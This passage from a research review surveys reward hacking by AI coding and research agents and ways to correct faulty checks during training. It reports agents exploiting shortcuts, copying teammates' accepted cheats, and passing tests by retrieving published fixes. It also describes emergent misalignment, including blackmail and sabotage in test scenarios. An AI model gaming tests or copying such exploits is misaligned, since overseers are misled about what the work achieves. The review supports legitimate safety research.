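| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Average | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The average reduction is 6.2 points (95% interval 3.0 to 9.5), and much of it comes from GPT-5.4. Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half its runs. In the runs where it did record some, its rate was 46.8%.

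The rates without the warning are harder to interpret. Looking up a customer's past values is a sensible way to predict that customer's future behaviour, and it fails here only because the held-out data contain new customers. The judges also counted submissions where the shortcut arose through ordinary model fitting. The rate with the warning is better evidence that agents ignored the intended goal, although it can also include accidental use.

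In the runs that both judges had classified as reward hacking, another judge found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of cases. Agents that noticed the shortcut did not always recognise that it was invalid. DeepSeek presented it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of these runs and explicitly questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%, but submitted the result anyway.

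The effect of dataset size supports the idea that agents take a shortcut when it is easier than the task. The average rate of taking the shortcut fell from 70.7% with 100 examples to 47.9% with 100,000, probably because more data made the real pattern easier to learn. The task with overlapping individuals did not follow this trend, perhaps because looking up past values remained the easiest way to get a high score.

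Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment did not help either. They hacked the reward in 56.3% of runs when asked and 55.6% when not. In the graphics-processor study by Zhao and colleagues, having agents review their work for signs of exploitation helped at some settings but not others. On a second set of optimisation tasks, one version of the review raised the rate of exploitation from 44.1% to 64.8%.

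Instructions had a much larger effect in *ImpossibleBench*. On one set of tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt, which told it to pass all the tests, and 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. On tasks from real software projects, an option to hand the problem to a person reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

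One likely reason for the difference is that these prompts gave the agent an acceptable way to finish without a passing score. Under the *BAITBENCH* instructions, agents had to keep experimenting until someone interrupted them, and the validity rule did not remove this pressure to improve the score.

### How exploits spread between agents

Agents that work in teams can also learn exploits from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems from *ImpossibleBench* in which one test expected the wrong output. Their instructions were not to write special cases for the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that broke these rules to pass the faulty test counted as cheating. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

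When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat. Some problems are easier to cheat on, so an agent whose teammates cheated may have been more likely to cheat anyway. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw.

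| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate before seeing any cheat is much higher than when it works alone. Much of the difference seems to come from telling team agents, in one sentence of their instructions, that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid added that sentence for agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record when he removed it. The rule against cheating was the same in both cases.

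Agents may copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed, or because it shows them how to cheat. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. But 59 of 172 agents cheated even after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, so seeing the example also had an effect. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

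The order of events also affected whether a warning worked. When a teammate warned that the test was faulty, 82% of agents cheated if the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the record did not say whether it had. In networks of 256 agents with no acceptance labels, cheating spread from one planted agent to 30% of the others after three further rounds, or to 12% with warnings.

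Cheating carried over to new problems, but mostly within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models to exploit a weak test system, then gave the models' code to other agents as examples. They counted an exploit as copied only if the code used the known method and the program passed the weak check but failed a stricter one.

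After seeing ten examples from one source model, Claude Opus 4.7 copied its exploit in 84.9% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. A second source model's exploit spread less, probably because it looked out of place, while the first looked like ordinary test configuration. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, a Claude model resisted and the OpenAI models did not, so resistance depends on the exploit and the setting as well as the model's developer.

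A low exploit rate on the first attempt can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 used an exploit in 0.8% of first attempts. When its first program failed and it received test feedback, it used an exploit in 14.5% of the remaining cases after seeing three examples. These cases were harder than average, so both repeated failure and task difficulty may have contributed to the increase.

Whether an exploit spreads along a chain of agents depends on how quickly honest programs replace it. Suppose a small share x of the accepted programs contain an exploit, and the next agent sees k of them. The chance that it sees exactly one exploit is about kx. Let θ be the chance that it then copies the exploit, and u the chance that it writes an honest program that passes when it sees no exploits. The next generation therefore contains about kxθ exploits for every u honest programs, so the share of exploits becomes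 approximately

(kθ / u) × x.

The exploit spreads if kθ / u exceeds 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples (k = 5) and a 10% chance of copying (θ = 0.1), kθ / u is 0.63 when the agent solves 80% of tasks (u = 0.8), but 2.5 when it solves 20%. The exploit spreads more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest programs to dilute it. Hu and colleagues saw the exploit spread this way in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains on hard tasks. The comments justifying it also became more common and more persuasive along these chains.

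Exploits can also spread through written plans. Source models trained to write code put their exploits into plans that other agents then followed. Llama 3.3 70B used an exploit on 40.9% of the problems when it had repeated feedback and plans from the first source model, but on none when it had plans from an ordinary model.

### Wider effects of learning to exploit

Reinforcement learning can make exploitation more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek V3 with R1-Zero, a closely related model trained with further reinforcement learning, on identical tasks. The exploit rate was 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero.

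Learning to exploit a check may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to exploit programming tasks also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The training had not directly rewarded these behaviours. Researchers call this broader change *emergent misalignment*.

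Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told it about possible exploits. They used model judges to score its behaviour in conversations and two workplace scenarios. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system, and in the other, it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Misaligned behaviour increased as the model learned to exploit the tests, but not in training runs where it never learned to do so.

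*Inoculation prompting* prevented most of this effect by describing the exploit in the training instructions as acceptable in this setting. The model still learns the exploit, but its behaviour elsewhere changes much less. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained this way had misalignment scores close to those of models that had never learned to exploit the tests. This suggests the wider harm comes partly from an association between exploiting tests and other bad behaviour, which the new instructions weaken.

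The remedy does not always work. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. They also trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents to teach it the more favourable view of exploitation in advance. The model then described exploitation more positively, but after learning to exploit the tests, it became more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents. A model's stated view of exploitation therefore did not reliably predict how later training would affect it.

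Inoculation may also leave problems that ordinary evaluations miss. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code and other bad behaviour, with instructions that presented the behaviour as acceptable. The models behaved well on standard questions, but bad behaviour returned when a prompt resembled the training instructions, even if it had the opposite meaning. This happened less when the models trained on their own outputs or when the examples included reasoning, both of which are closer to reinforcement learning.

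Adding good examples to the training data had a similar weakness. After training on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when Dubiński and colleagues asked for them in a code format. These experiments used supervised examples instead of rewards from a faulty check, so the rates may not apply to agents that learn exploits through reinforcement learning.

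## Correcting and renewing the proxy as the agent improves

Developers measure a check's error rates on their agent's current answers. Training then changes those answers, so the old error rates may no longer apply.

### Why an accurate proxy loses accuracy

Suppose half of the functions an agent writes to compute a median are right, another 5% sort the list and take the middle element, and the other 45% don't sort it. The tests accept the first two kinds and reject the third. Training then makes each accepted kind 20 times as common relative to the rejected kind.

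| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 87.3% |
| Wrong but accepted | 5% | 8.7% |
| Wrong and rejected | 45% | 3.9% |
| *f* | 10% | 69% |

The agent has improved a great deal, and 91% of accepted functions are right, the same share as before training. But *f* has risen from 10% to 69%, because training removed the mistakes that the tests detect and left the ones they miss. The tests can now do little to correct the agent. In the idealised training that Moya and colleagues analyse, the acceptance rate never falls, but the share of hacked answers can rise, fall or stay the same.

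Stronger agents may also make mistakes that are harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi describe a check that uses no reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. These figures come from fixed sets of answers, but *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) followed a check during training. It found that the check's error rate rose when the check stayed fixed and fell when it trained alongside the agent.

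*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checks for robots, concludes that a correction made once no longer holds after the next round of training. The same applies to rewards corrected for known error rates and to plans based on a pilot. Developers have to measure the error rates again and repeat the pilot using the new agent's answers.

### Renewing the proxy with expert feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, repeatedly updated a proxy during training with a small number of expert critiques. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. Larger Claude models played the expert, and a copy of each agent's original model served as the proxy. In one version of the method, the expert's critiques become a rubric for the proxy:

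1. The expert criticises and scores a sample of the agent's current outputs.
2. A strong model writes 10 to 20 rubrics, each from ten of these critiques. The system keeps the three rubrics that agree best with the expert on a separate sample.
3. The agent trains for 50 steps on the proxy's scores.
4. The expert scores about 100 new outputs. If the average has clearly fallen, the process returns to step 1. Otherwise, the agent trains for another 50 steps.

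The regular checks matter because Ye and Benton found it difficult to reverse the damage once the agent had learned to exploit the proxy.

They measured agreement by correlating the two graders' advantages for outputs on the same task, then averaging over tasks. Suppose the expert gives four stories 70, 60, 50 and 40 points, and the proxy gives them 80, 60, 70 and 50. The correlation is 0.8. The proxy's scores average ten points higher, but this doesn't affect training, which uses only the score differences within a group.

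The measure has a theoretical basis. If a small update changes each output's probability in proportion to the proxy's advantage, the expert's average score changes by about

η × E[expert reward × proxy advantage],

where η is the size of the update. Training on the proxy should therefore raise the expert's score as long as the two are positively correlated. In the experiments, however, the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. The approximation was usually too optimistic, perhaps because a few faults, such as incoherence or excessive length, can make quality collapse suddenly. Measuring the correlation precisely also takes about a thousand expert scores.

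Agreement fell during training for every kind of proxy, but at very different speeds. Proxies given only the expert's instructions became misleading within a few hundred steps. Those also given examples of the expert's grading could start with high agreement, but the agent learned to exploit them sooner than proxies with rubrics. The rubrics helped mainly in the first round, and later rewrites barely raised the expert's score.

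Fine-tuning the proxy worked better when it learned from the expert's written reasoning. A proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores regained its agreement with the expert after each update, but the expert's score began to fall again within 200 steps. Proxies trained to reproduce the full critiques lasted much longer, and Ye and Benton updated them every 500 to 800 steps for Qwen. A proxy trained on the critiques without the scores did just as well.

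The table shows each method's improvement as a percentage of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores. Direct training took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs and raised the expert's score by 39 points for Qwen and 18 for Haiku.

| Agent | Updates to the proxy | Share of possible gain | Reduction in expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | None, stopping at the peak | 8% | |
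| Qwen3 8B | New rubrics | Up to 35% | About 50-fold |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuning, fewer labels | About 80% | Up to 20-fold |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuning, more labels | 100% | 3-fold |
| Haiku 4.5 | None, stopping at the peak | 39% | |
| Haiku 4.5 | New rubrics | About 35% | About 30-fold |
| Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10-fold |

Ye and Benton also restarted Qwen's training from the beginning with proxies saved from different rounds. All of these proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained agent's stories, but only those that had learned from later stories recovered the full gain. Good agreement at the start therefore does not show how long a proxy will stay useful as the agent improves.

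Each method had only one or two training runs, and the "expert" was itself a language model. Recovering 100% of the gain therefore means recovering it on that model's scores, which are another proxy. Even training directly on those scores eventually made the outputs repetitive, and the researchers had to choose when to stop training.

### A critic that trains against the agent

An expert can update a proxy every few hundred steps, but a critic can adapt continuously. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to find flaws in the agent's answers while the agent learns to avoid them.

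The method suits answers that must meet many requirements at once. Let R(x, y, c) be 1 if answer y to task x meets requirement c, and 0 otherwise. The answer is right only if the lowest of these values is 1. Checking every requirement is expensive, and a program has too many possible inputs to test them all. The critic therefore looks for a requirement that the answer fails, and the two models pursue opposite goals:

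max over agents, min over critics, of E[R(x, y, c)].

One round of training has four steps:

1. The agent writes 8 to 10 answers to each task.
2. The critic names a likely flaw in each answer, such as a false claim or an input that makes the program fail.
3. An outside check confirms or refutes the flaw. The critic earns 1 and the agent 0 if the flaw is real. Otherwise, the agent earns 1 and the critic 0.
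4. Training makes the agent's successful answers more likely relative to its failed ones, and the critic's confirmed criticisms more likely relative to its refuted ones.

For the incomplete median function, a good critic would suggest testing the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The outside check would run a reference solution on it, get 2.5, and compare that with the agent's answer of 3. For biographies, the check first confirms that the text contains the disputed claim, so the critic can't earn a reward by inventing one. It then looks the claim up in Wikipedia.

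The table compares this with checking every claim in eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3 8B, and with running all available tests on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

| | Untrained | Checking everything | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: share of claims that are correct | 65.3% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Biographies: outside checks during training | | 439,000 | 77,000 |
| Programs: average benchmark score | 55.1 | 55.9 | 56.6 |
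| Programs: tests run during training | | 7.86 million | 192,000 |

The savings are clearer than the gains in quality. The lead on programming is only 0.7 points, and the runs were not repeated. On biographies, three runs with the smaller Qwen3 4B gave 83.1% against 79.3%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for each method.

Freezing the critic shows why it needs to keep learning. When the critic was frozen, the share of its tests for programs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for a critic still in training stayed above 39%. The agent with the frozen critic scored 92.1% on HumanEval, compared with 93.3% for the agent whose critic kept training, but this is a difference of only two problems.

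On biographies, the agent with the frozen critic learned to say less. It made 17.8 correct claims per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the agent with the trained critic made 21.6. The share of claims that were correct was still slightly higher with the frozen critic, at 82.5% against 81.7%, so this share is also a proxy that an agent can raise by leaving things out.

The method depends heavily on the outside check. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct claims was 60.7%, slightly below the untrained agent's 61.9%. The check could also be wrong in less obvious ways. A language model wrote the reference solutions, and the researchers kept those that passed the original tests. If those tests omit lists of even length, an incomplete median function could become the reference, and the critic would then earn a reward for reporting a flaw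 in a correct function. Using GPT-4o to write the references gave almost the same final score (56.5), which is evidence against a large problem specific to one model family.

A check that learns without outside evidence can become more lenient. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model used the same weights to write answers and judge them. Its measured reward rose while its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. Shared training can work if something else limits this leniency. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains a model to tell the most common answer to a problem from less common ones. The labels are noisy, but for Llama 3.2 3B more than 90% of the rewards remained accurate throughout training.

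### The argument that no single reward is enough

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that no fixed reward for coding agents can remain effective as the agents improve. Users rarely state everything they want, so every check covers only part of their intent, and training encourages the agent to exploit what the check misses. A check must also be practical to run at scale, reflect what the user wants, and withstand exploitation, which is a hard combination to achieve. Tests are easy to scale and fairly robust but cover little of the user's intent. Model judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and human experts cost too much.

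The team's strongest evidence comes from training an agent to fix software issues. The tests checked only the finished code, so the agent could pass by finding the published fix online. Runs that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The researchers added a monitor that read the whole record of each run and penalised such shortcuts. Between rounds of training, a reviewing agent searched recent runs for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list.

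Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed with a known shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so the monitored agent would have looked worse on test results alone. But the same monitor was used to penalise shortcuts and to measure them, so a pass that used a shortcut it didn't detect was counted as legitimate.

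The Qwen Team found different weaknesses in other rewards. Judges that read a web page's code encouraged longer and longer code, while one that clicked through the page in a browser did not. Feedback from the company's engineers was useful for training, but only 3.5% of their replies after the initial request were positive and 76.6% were neutral. For complete software projects, an evaluating agent sometimes repaired the code before grading it. With better instructions, it chose the best of up to four projects 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, but even more detailed instructions lowered this to 59.6%. Training on projects that this evaluator approved gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for an equal number chosen at random. Training on all the projects, about twice as many, gave 24.8.

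These results show that different tasks need different checks and that repairing a check can help, but not that every fixed check must eventually fail. A program that verifies formal proofs, for example, does not become less accurate when the prover improves.

More capable agents do not always exploit a weak check more often. The best evidence comes from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), which looked for exploitation among passing solutions on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. On tasks that each developer's models had passed, the exploitation rate rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

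The decline may not be due to the models alone. Most exploits copied a solution from the project's version history, and the researchers did not equalize the models' access to that history or to the internet. The newest models also passed fewer tasks, although this explains little of the drop. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had an exploit rate of 67%. Even if the newest agents are more honest, their honest mistakes can still pass the tests.

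### Auditing passes and repairing the check

Luo and colleagues call a pass *unearned* if the agent got credit without doing the intended task. Their procedure for finding and repairing such passes could apply to almost any check that keeps a record of what the agent did:

1. Collect the runs that passed, and scan them automatically for warning signs such as access to the grader's files.
2. Have a judge read each run and classify the pass as legitimate, unearned, or a deliberate exploit. A deliberate exploit requires evidence of how the agent did it, that it meant to, and that the act could affect the grade.
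3. Have a second judge look for evidence against the first verdict. If they disagree, a third model decides.
4. Find the weakness that allowed the exploit and make the smallest change that removes it.
5. Replay the old exploit, which should now fail, and run a known good solution, which should still pass.
6. Let agents attempt the repaired task afresh, and audit any new passes in the same way.

The audit covered 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. Two of the researchers agreed on the verdict in 31 cases and disagreed in another eight. The audit's verdicts matched theirs in all 31, but these were the clearer cases, and 31 matches are still consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%.

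Looking only for cheating would miss many faulty passes. Among 104 tasks that GPT-5.1 Codex passed on SWE-Bench Pro, the audit found 2 passes that involved deliberate exploits and 29 that were unearned for other reasons. In one example from another benchmark, the agent put the tests in a new file, although the grading rubric required them to go in an existing one. It still got full credit, and nothing suggested that it was trying to fool the grader.

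Step 6 matters because replaying an exploit tests only one route to the answer. In one task, a repair removed the solution from the version history, and the recorded exploit failed as intended. But a readable copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. In another task, three models had downloaded the same robot description from different places, so the repair had to block all network access. Afterwards, Fable 5 solved the task honestly in one of three attempts, and the other models failed.

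The researchers followed only three tasks through repair, and a few clean attempts cannot prove that no shortcut remains. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding a shortcut, ten attempts will all miss it 21% of the time. The audit also covers only passes, so it cannot find false rejections. To estimate *t* as well as *f*, a developer has to examine a sample of rejected answers.

### What each remedy costs and misses

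| Remedy | Main cost | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Expert feedback during training | Thousands of critiques per training run | The expert's own mistakes, and exploitation between updates |
| A critic in training | A second model to train, and tens of thousands of outside checks | Flaws the critic never names, and errors in the outside check |
| A behaviour monitor | Reading every run, and a regular search for new tricks | Unrecognised tricks, and honest mistakes that pass the tests |
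| Audit and repair | Two or three judge calls per pass, then repairs and fresh runs | False rejections, rare shortcuts, and mistakes the judges share |

The best way to correct the proxy depends mostly on what outside evidence is available. Where programs or reference works can settle individual points, a critic can use that evidence efficiently. Stories and research plans can't be checked this way, so expert feedback is more practical for them. A monitor or audit adds information about how the agent reached its answer, which tests of the finished work don't provide. Training an agent on incorrect tests also helps by making it less likely to follow a bad check, but it doesn't fix the check itself.

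### How hidden tests lose their independence

Developers need hidden tests to find out whether a remedy worked, but using the results to guide the next revision makes those tests part of the feedback. Suppose a hidden test shows that the median function fails on 1, 2, 3, 4, and the agent fixes it. The function is better, but passing that test is no longer independent evidence that it works on unseen lists. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) follows the rule that a version revised using hidden results needs a new hidden evaluation.

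Even a bare verdict reveals something. Suppose an agent receives k yes-or-no messages about its performance on n hidden tasks. There are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of messages, each of which could lead to a different final version. The hidden score must be reliable for all these versions at once. With 95% confidence, a standard bound says that the final version's hidden score exceeds its true accuracy by no more than

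√[(k ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n)].

The table gives this margin for 1,000 hidden tasks. An exact score on these tasks can take 1,001 values, so it can reveal about as much as ten yes-or-no messages.

| Feedback from the hidden tasks | Possible overstatement |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9 points |
| 10 yes-or-no messages | 7.0 points |
| 100 yes-or-no messages | 19.0 points |
| 10 exact scores | 19.0 points |

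*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the same idea to decide when an agent may adopt a new version of itself. The agent learns only whether each version was accepted, and the statistical test allows for every possible sequence of these decisions. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) tested an attack on hidden benchmarks. The attack inflated scores more when the benchmark reported results for separate tasks than when it reported only new records in the overall score.

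These bounds describe the worst case, and ordinary research has usually done better. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that gains on older machine-learning benchmarks mostly carried over to new test sets, despite years of reuse. But when the researchers told agents to maximise a validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Under normal instructions, agents that received one-bit feedback did at least as well as those that saw full scores. Developers may therefore be able to reveal much less about the validation score without slowing the agent's progress.

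Some experiments avoid the problem by keeping the final tests out of the feedback loop. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents used 151 recordings to improve a program that identifies Quran recitations, and the researchers scored only the final version on another 107. They also removed the expected answers from the failure reports, because an earlier version of the experiment had let the agents see those answers.
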